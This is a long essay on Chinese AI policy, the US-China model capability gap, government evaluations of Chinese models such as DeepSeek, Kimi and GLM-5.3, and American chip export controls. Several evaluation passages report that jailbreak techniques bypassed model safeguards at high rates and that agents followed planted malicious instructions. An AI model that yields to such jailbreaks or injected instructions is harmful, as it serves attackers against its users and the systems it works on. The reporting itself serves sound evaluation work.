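People who don't read Chinese sometimes assume that nobody in China talks about the risks of AI, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Ding had found counterexamples by 2019, including Zhou Zhihua, who leads a laboratory at Nanjing University and had argued that researchers should stay away from human-level AI even if it is possible.

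China has also now published plenty of official text, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) brings together. The main binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration issued in 2023. Companies whose public AI services could sway opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values" and don't discriminate. A recommended national standard from April 2025 gives test criteria for 31 kinds of risk, most of which concern content, fairness and reliability.

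Chinese policy addresses catastrophic AI risks mainly in other documents. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and makes "prevent loss of control" a governing principle. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

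So Chinese officials have some concern for AI safety, but China's rules do not guard against catastrophic risks. The framework is voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that existing measures mainly target content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risks.

### Whether China's leaders are racing to build general AI

It is much harder to tell whether China's leaders are trying to beat the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that they are not. The State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious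 state project would probably require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it, and the five-year plan mentions general AI, though cautiously. *China's AI Strategy*, a 2025 essay by the Chinese scholar Di, urges the state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. Di isn't speaking for the government, and he describes a contest for users rather than for AGI, but an American official might reasonably see that as a race too.

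Some of the arguments that China isn't racing towards AGI are weaker than they seem. Neither Beijing nor Washington has pooled its country's computing power, so by that test neither government is racing. The American race, if that is the right description, takes place inside private companies, and one of the White House's own AI advisers has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Low Chinese spending is also ambiguous. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they may be unable to spend more. The reason for the low spending matters to planners in Washington, because a government uninterested in AGI might stay uninterested if it had more chips, while one that was merely short of chips would pursue it.

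The public evidence fits a leadership that wants economic benefits from AI and is letting companies pursue AGI. It fits less well with a state-led crash programme, though a secret programme would not appear in an industrial policy document. A sudden effort to gather chips under central control would be much stronger evidence of a race than another speech about leading the world.

### How a specialist reads a Chinese document

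A specialist's first job is to find the right text. Ding told McKinsey that he had come across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy that few Western analysts had looked at, written by Tencent and a think tank under the industry ministry. He emailed translated chapters to colleagues, and these emails grew into his newsletter.

The specialist then has to judge how much the text matters. A State Council plan outranks a ministry's action plan, and both outrank a professor's essay, although all three may look equally official in English. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan ranks the AI+ policy below the 2017 plan and the 2023 generative AI rules, but above many other regulations and standards. He expected the AI+ policy to lead to policies for particular industries, as the 2017 plan had, and one for energy had already appeared.

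Some Chinese terms have no exact English equivalent. The usual term for AGI, 通用人工智能, also means "general-purpose AI", so the line in the five-year plan may refer to widely useful systems rather than machines that match people at everything. Chinese also uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". A translator who always picks the same one will overstate Chinese policymakers' concern about either accidents or enemies.

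Finally, the specialist checks what happens after a policy is issued. *Translation*, by Triolo and Kania, is an English version of the industry ministry's follow-up to the 2017 plan, including targets for 2020 that readers could compare with results. Sheehan looked at whether local governments, many of which are short of money, could afford the AI+ policy. If AI policy depends on local officials doing what Beijing wants, their budgets may matter more than the policy's wording.

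In 2022, members of an online group on China and global priorities interviewed 15 China researchers and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several researchers warned against treating China as a single actor or explaining every decision by what Xi wants. Others warned against attributing everything to Chinese culture or, conversely, expecting China to develop as Europe did. Most thought knowing Chinese was important, but they disagreed about how much a researcher needs, and one thought advanced Chinese was unnecessary.

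The researchers also disagreed about self-censorship. Some thought everyone who works on China censors themselves to keep their access, while others thought the problem was exaggerated. One had felt pressure from a Western editor to be more critical of China than the evidence justified. The interviewers found most of the researchers through their own contacts, mainly at European universities, so the interviews are more useful for identifying possible mistakes than for estimating how common they are.

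### Whether corrections change decisions

When Schneider proposed that philanthropists pay for more public analysis of China, a longtime China analyst at the CIA replied that they did not think lack of understanding was a major cause of the risk of war between the United States and China, or of the most important parts of American policy. The analyst thought material interests, ideology and organisations' self-interest mattered more, but that better public analysis was still well worth having because it was so cheap. The analyst guessed, surely with some exaggeration, that another CSET would cost about as much as one training flight by a fighter jet.

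The analyst also thought spies have less of an advantage over outside analysts than many people assume. Secret intelligence helps a lot with military questions, such as how well a weapon works. But nobody knows the answers to broad questions about what China will do, possibly not even Xi, so a good outside analyst can compete.

The history of the spending estimates supports the analyst's doubts. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* said that CSET's lower count, if correct, would undercut some of the reasons for the United States to spend more. Two months later, the White House announced it would raise non-military AI research spending to $2 billion a year by 2022, about twice the level in its 2020 budget. Officials had other good reasons to fund research, so the increase doesn't show that they ignored the count, but the count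 clearly didn't stop them. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, later told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Specialists can provide this kind of judgement. This may be the closest example of a correction that had consequences, but the story doesn't show whether the official's conclusion affected any funding decision.

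There is clearer evidence that officials use specialists' work than that specialists' corrections change decisions. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute includes Creemers and colleagues' translation of the 2017 plan in its *In Their Own Words* series. Former CSET staff also helped design the 2022 chip export controls, although their expertise served competition with China rather than correcting a mistake. Successful corrections may be hard to see, because an official who drops a bad idea seldom announces it. Still, published accounts don't link any of the corrections in this section to a changed decision, so someone choosing a career shouldn't assume that being right will be enough to change policy.

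Misreadings can do damage even when correcting them has little effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

The CIA analyst's point about cost is also a stronger reason for a government to hire analysts than for a graduate to become one. A few more analysts would cost the United States almost nothing, but each would give up years that could have gone to other work on AI risk. Schneider himself told newcomers that policy analysis has more applicants than jobs, even in a field as small as Chinese technology. If good analysis is cheap and valuable but jobs are scarce, a donor who funds a job may add more than another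 applicant.

### What machine translation has changed

Machine translation has made it much quicker to get the gist of a Chinese document. One of the researchers interviewed in 2022 already used it to skim texts and decide which to read properly. The translator whose article ChinAI featured in 2024 compared AI translation to McDonald's, cheap and good enough for many people, and expected the best human translators to survive like chefs in expensive restaurants. She thought newcomers with average skills would have to become one of the best or combine translation with something else. AI models have improved a lot since then, so her warning probably applies even more strongly now.

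Translation alone is not enough to understand Chinese AI policy. Schmidt and CNAS got the 2017 plan's 2025 goal wrong even though a good English translation was available. Sheehan's insight about local officials came from knowing how the Party promotes people, which a reader could hardly work out from the text. Even a perfect machine translation doesn't reveal what an editor has removed, such as the missing paragraph in Amodei's essay.

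AI can increasingly help with these tasks too. A current model can compare two versions of an essay, explain how the State Council outranks a ministry, or point out that 安全 has two meanings. Human specialists probably have the greatest remaining advantage where the information isn't written down, such as knowing which officials take a policy seriously or getting a candid answer from someone who trusts them. One of the interviewed researchers spent six months in China before getting a single interview. 80,000 Hours still lists translation and publication advising among the jobs to aim for, but someone who spends 18 months learning Mandarin today will probably find it more useful for conversation than for reading.

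## How DeepSeek and later Chinese models changed the demand for expertise

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems in steps before answering. R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts R1's cost at about a thirtieth of o1's. DeepSeek also published papers explaining how it trained its models.

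DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and the widely reported cost was for V3. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which saves a lot of computing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers one training run and excludes earlier experiments and salaries.

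Some people doubted the figure, but anyone can check it roughly from the report. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that comes to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is plausible, at a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. Using a more complete model, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours.

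### Why R1 came as a surprise

Investors reacted on 27 January 2025, a month after DeepSeek released V3 and published its training cost. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value that day, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, and Donald Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives V3 a composite benchmark score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

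R1 wasn't obviously closer to the frontier than earlier open-weight models, either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, while Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, was 71 days behind in July 2024. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

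The newer facts were that DeepSeek was Chinese and had used so little computing. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as V3 took, for similar or worse results, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, so R1 also started an argument about whether those rules worked.

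People who followed Chinese AI already knew of DeepSeek. In November 2024 Jordan Schneider's newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of an interview with its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. He said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". American investors and officials could have read the translation two months before the crash, but, as with the 2017 plan, too few of those who needed it did. ChinaTalk's readers would have known that DeepSeek was a serious developer, though the newsletter didn't predict the crash.

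### How far behind Chinese models are at the end of 2026

Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now test Chinese models regularly. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models. On hacking tests, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for a later model. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence that sounds much smaller.

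| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026, in China Daily | Top Chinese models, benchmark scores | About 3% |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
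| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |

Bloomberg's 3% was down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. But a percentage gap shrinks when a test becomes too easy. If an American model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and a Chinese model answers 80, the Chinese score is 16% lower. If they improve to 99 and 96, the Chinese score is only 3% lower, but the Chinese model still makes four times as many mistakes as the American one. China Daily doesn't name the benchmarks, so it is hard to know how much of the narrowing is real.

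CAISI's method avoids this problem. It estimates each model's ability *θ* and each task's difficulty *δ* from the results, modeling the odds of success as e^(*θ* − *δ*). On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. They were only six percentage points apart on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test on which both score near the maximum.

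The choice of tests matters just as much. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind rather than eight. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers can't see. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to.

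Raschka's figure also depends on the date. The gap was 64 days when the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The gap up to that date was 52 days, which is a better measure of what Chinese companies can build. In use, the model may be further behind. It ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 real work sessions, according to a report on a Chinese technology site (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*).

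The hacking gap is partly deliberate, because Moonshot chose to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits (working attacks on software flaws), according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) still found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three simulated networks, which implies a gap of about five months. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) went further and concluded that the US no longer has a six-month lead in cybersecurity. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because the report's main example was GLM-5.3, for which Barry estimated a gap of six to seven months.

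All these estimates leave out unreleased models, and American developers probably have more of these than Chinese developers do. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Whether the gap is three months or eight hardly matters for choosing a career, because developers will have released several more generations of models by the time someone who starts learning Mandarin now can use it at work. It matters more whether Chinese developers will still be within about a year of the frontier then. By nearly every estimate, they have stayed that close since R1, but their shortage of chips could change that.

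### Decisions in Beijing that affect everyone

When Chinese models are nearly as capable as American ones, Chinese developers' decisions matter more to the rest of the world. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

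Chinese models had improved quickly. In July, government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack the software that runs web pages in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained the ability to run arbitrary code in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

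Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. Epoch AI gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

Nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. If Chinese models were two years behind, defenders would have had two years to prepare for the abilities that Z.ai's release spread, but now they get a few months. Attackers have also started to use Chinese models. The House committees cite public reports that the person who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

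The smaller gap makes influence over a Chinese developer more valuable than it was in 2018, but no easier to get. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills suggest that some managers at both companies take the risks seriously, though there is no sign that outside advice affected either decision.

### Studying Chinese models from abroad

The clearest growth in demand is for people who can test models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI published its first results by the end of September, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests,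 compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they came across.

CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one. Seven months later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Because findings can go out of date this quickly, evaluating these models needs permanent staff.

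CAISI (2026) later compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, with American models and found that it matched one from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking. CAISI then tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July and GLM-5.3 in September. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). Nonprofits can do this work too. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which refused none of its hacking or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

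Most of this testing requires little knowledge of China. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented or government-owned servers rather than on DeepSeek's, and an engineer in London who speaks only English could do the same. The engineer would need powerful hardware, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Even the compressed parameters would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model would take more memory.

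Engineers can study a model's weights to learn what it does, but not who approved its release, which safety tests the managers ignored or what the company plans next. Finding that out still takes contacts and knowledge of Chinese. A China specialist and an engineer working together could probably learn more than two specialists or two engineers. For example, the engineer could measure how easily GLM-5.3's safeguards fail, and the specialist could find out whether Z.ai knew about the weakness and whom to tell.

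Access to the weights may not last. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models. This could limit outside testing. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, engineers abroad would learn less, and people with contacts inside the companies would become more valuable.

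### More analysts, mostly working on competition

R1 also brought more people into the field, which makes each additional one less valuable. 80,000 Hours had already noticed growing interest in China careers after its 2018 guide, but there is still no good count of the analysts who work on Chinese AI or the money that funds them. The remaining evidence is indirect. Matt Sheehan co-directs a China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the head of another think tank interviewed one of his analysts about the model for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). During their seven-month investigation, the House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models.

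Analysts may also have to work much faster. A 2026 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. The Chinese website Huxiu (虎嗅网) carried a translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is too short to get to know a developer, so the department would need people who had already read the developer's papers and followed its earlier models.

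Suppose that since 2024 the importance of understanding Chinese AI has doubled and the number of analysts has tripled. If returns diminish as assumed earlier for coordination work, one more analyst would add only two thirds as much as before, even though the subject matters more.

The new demand is mostly for work on competition, which that calculation misses because it treats all analysts as if they worked on the same problem. The House committees' recommendations have five headings: building American alternatives, finding out where Chinese models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing the copying of American models, and setting rules with allies. None of them is about reaching agreements with China. An analyst who wants to compare Chinese and American ways of preventing loss of control, or to work out which limits both governments might accept, may have hardly any more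 colleagues than in 2024 and find that most of the new jobs are in other work.

### Whether a closer race makes cooperation harder

If the two countries are nearly level, they may find it harder to agree on limits. 80,000 Hours cites power transition theory, a disputed idea in political science that conflict becomes more likely as a dissatisfied challenger catches up with a dominant country. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, nearly level states race when they have little fear of catastrophe. The House committees' response to the narrowing gap looks more like a plan to race than to accept limits.

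A small gap also makes it less useful for one side to hold back alone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Those months allowed a lot of repairs, though the head start could last only until Anthropic's rivals caught up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore went too far when it argued in June that progress in open-weight models made it pointless to debate the restrictions.

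Suppose the world needs 24 months to prepare for a dangerous capability. If China is 12 months behind, the United States can provide 12 months by holding back alone, and an agreement would add the other 12. If China is three months behind, holding back alone provides only three months, and an agreement would add 21. The agreement is then worth 1.75 times as much, so working towards it has a higher expected value unless the narrower gap has cut the chance of success by more than 43%.

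Nobody knows whether DeepSeek and later Chinese models have changed the demand for expertise. With a small lead, the United States has more to lose by pausing if China doesn't, so in the trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* describes, it needs much more trust in China before holding back makes sense. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Sheehan hoped for something "short of cooperation", such as technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model for now. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Model testers could help supply the data, but people who know both countries are better suited to addressing the difference in how the two sides see the risks.

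The 24-month example also assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace while the Americans waited. The House committees argue that much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, whose answers Chinese companies collected through fraudulent accounts and used for training. If that is right, an American pause would slow both countries and so be more useful than the size of the gap suggests. GLM-5.3 is some evidence against this, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. But other strong American models were available by then, and Z.ai could have trained on their answers. Someone who can follow Chinese developers' papers and talk to their engineers might be able to estimate how much they depend on copying, which would help American officials judge how much time a pause would gain.

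## Chip export controls and the use of China expertise for competition

American officials trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China need to know which Chinese companies want the chips, who owns those companies and how they buy them. Anyone designing an agreement to limit AI development would need much the same knowledge, but since 2022 most of the demand for it has come from the officials.

### What the controls restrict

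The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule, summarised in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, equipment for making advanced chips, and supercomputer projects. Exporters of these items to China need a licence, and the bureau has usually applied a "presumption of denial", refusing unless it sees a strong reason to agree.

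The first rule applied only to chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections between chips and sold the result as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The bureau banned the H800 a year after the first rule, and Nvidia designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but good at running trained models. The law firm King & Spalding lists further rules from October and December 2024. The table gives the main changes.

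| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most advanced chips and chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to the H800 and similar chips |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce |
| April–July 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 |
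| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent many chips to Chinese companies |

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. An American laboratory must test each shipment, and China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers have. By December the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for China, but few had been sold, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). Beijing was part of the reason. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, and most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case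 import licenses* (2026). In November Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. Chinese companies had been using restricted chips in other countries' data centres, which the earlier rules did not clearly forbid. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. At V3's efficiency, that many chips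 could train another V3 in about five months, but they would be far too few to train a current frontier model.

### What knowledge of China went into them

To design the controls, officials had to know which foreign chips and machines Chinese companies could not replace. CSET, whose former staff helped with the 2022 rule, had spent years studying this. Its main founding donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the work on AI risk. Some research funding from donors worried about AI catastrophe therefore helped train people who worked on the controls.

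Enforcement depends more on Chinese company records. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is. An exporter in Ohio may not know who ultimately owns a cloud company in Malaysia, but someone who can read Chinese shareholder filings could find out.

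Their superiors may still ignore the answer. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

Some of the controls' best-known supporters also worry about AI catastrophe. In January 2025, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger called for strong controls in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Pottinger is a former White House official who speaks Mandarin and once reported from Beijing. Tarun Chhabra, who worked at CSET and then in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies rather than coexistence (Chhabra, 2025). Analysts at CNAS have pressed for stricter action against chip smuggling.

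### The argument that a lead buys time

Amodei made a fuller case later that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get the chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't get them, the United States and its allies would lead, and might stay ahead for a long time because AI helps to build better AI.

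This essay is about preventing Chinese military dominance, though people often cite it for the idea that a lead gives the United States time to work on safety. Amodei made that argument soon afterwards, in an interview with ChinaTalk. He argued that neither country can risk slowing down if they are level, but that if the United States is two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe.

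Anthropic's *2028* (2026) develops this argument. If Chinese developers were close behind, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls, along with measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the American lead is large.

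Supporters also see the controls as leverage in negotiations. Expecting to lose an AI race would give China more reason to accept a joint slowdown, while it has little reason to accept one if it expects to win. On this view, the United States should trade the controls away as part of an agreement instead of giving them up beforehand.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are good enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

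### The argument that controls add to the danger

A US lead over China makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time for safety work, and no American company can use the whole lead by itself. If OpenAI were two years ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of Google, slowing down for six months would put it behind Google. Fear of China also gives every American company an argument against regulation.

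The controls may also make China more determined. Amodei writes openly that a temporary American lead might become permanent. A Chinese official who believes this has good reason to build domestic chips whatever the expense, steal American models or, in the worst case, use force before it is too late. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one.

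Other critics object mainly to the talk of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that claiming it is could help start such a race. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar complaint in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), after a congressional commission called for an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, worries about anyone misusing advanced AI became worries about China in particular. Policymakers then combined a push for American leadership with an effort to slow China down.

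Someone can accept this criticism of talk of a race and still support the controls, because a government could restrict chips as it restricts missile parts, without announcing a contest for world dominance. In practice, though, American politicians have usually justified the controls by saying the United States needs to win.

### What DeepSeek changed

Amodei argued that R1 was roughly what anyone should have expected. A Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models with inferior chips, which seemed to show that the controls had failed. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. By his account, the comparable American models were developed about a year before V3, and V3 was about as good as they would have been with half the computing. Together, these estimates implied that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train,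 and he thought the real saving was no larger.

He also pointed out that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this number was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. Most of the argument about DeepSeek's "$6 million model" therefore concerned a small part of the company's spending.

This is a good defence of the controls' record up to January 2025, but his forecast held up less well over the next two years. The United States now has far more computing power than China, as he predicted, yet by most estimates the best Chinese models are only three to eight months behind. Anthropic blames loopholes and the copying of American models. There is some evidence for the loopholes. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted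 Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips, or perhaps half as many if most are newer models that use more power. Amodei had thought a million chips might be too many to smuggle.

So either too many chips got past the controls for a fair test, or a chip shortage matters less than he expected. Both could be partly true.

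### Evidence that would help settle it

Suppose the controls add 12 months to the American lead and, as in Amodei's example, developers spend a quarter of that time, three months, on safety. If the rivalry that comes with the controls brings dangerous AI forward by more than three months, the world has less time to prepare than it would without them. Nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers, but there is evidence about some of them.

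The share of the lead that goes to safety may be the easiest to observe. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down, though this was one company and six weeks is well short of six months. If American developers had a two-year lead and still released models as fast as they could, the argument for gaining time would be much weaker.

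The November rule should help show how much chips matter. If it works, Chinese developers will lose a lot of rented computing power in 2027, and their models should fall further behind American ones. If the gap doesn't grow, copying could be the reason. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. Without that measure, it would be hard to tell why the gap hadn't grown.

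Beijing limited imports of the H200, which suggests that it cared more about building a domestic chip industry than about getting these chips. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have let its companies buy every H200 that Washington allowed. The limits fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of China's present aims, but they also fit a government preparing for a longer race in which it can't rely on American suppliers.

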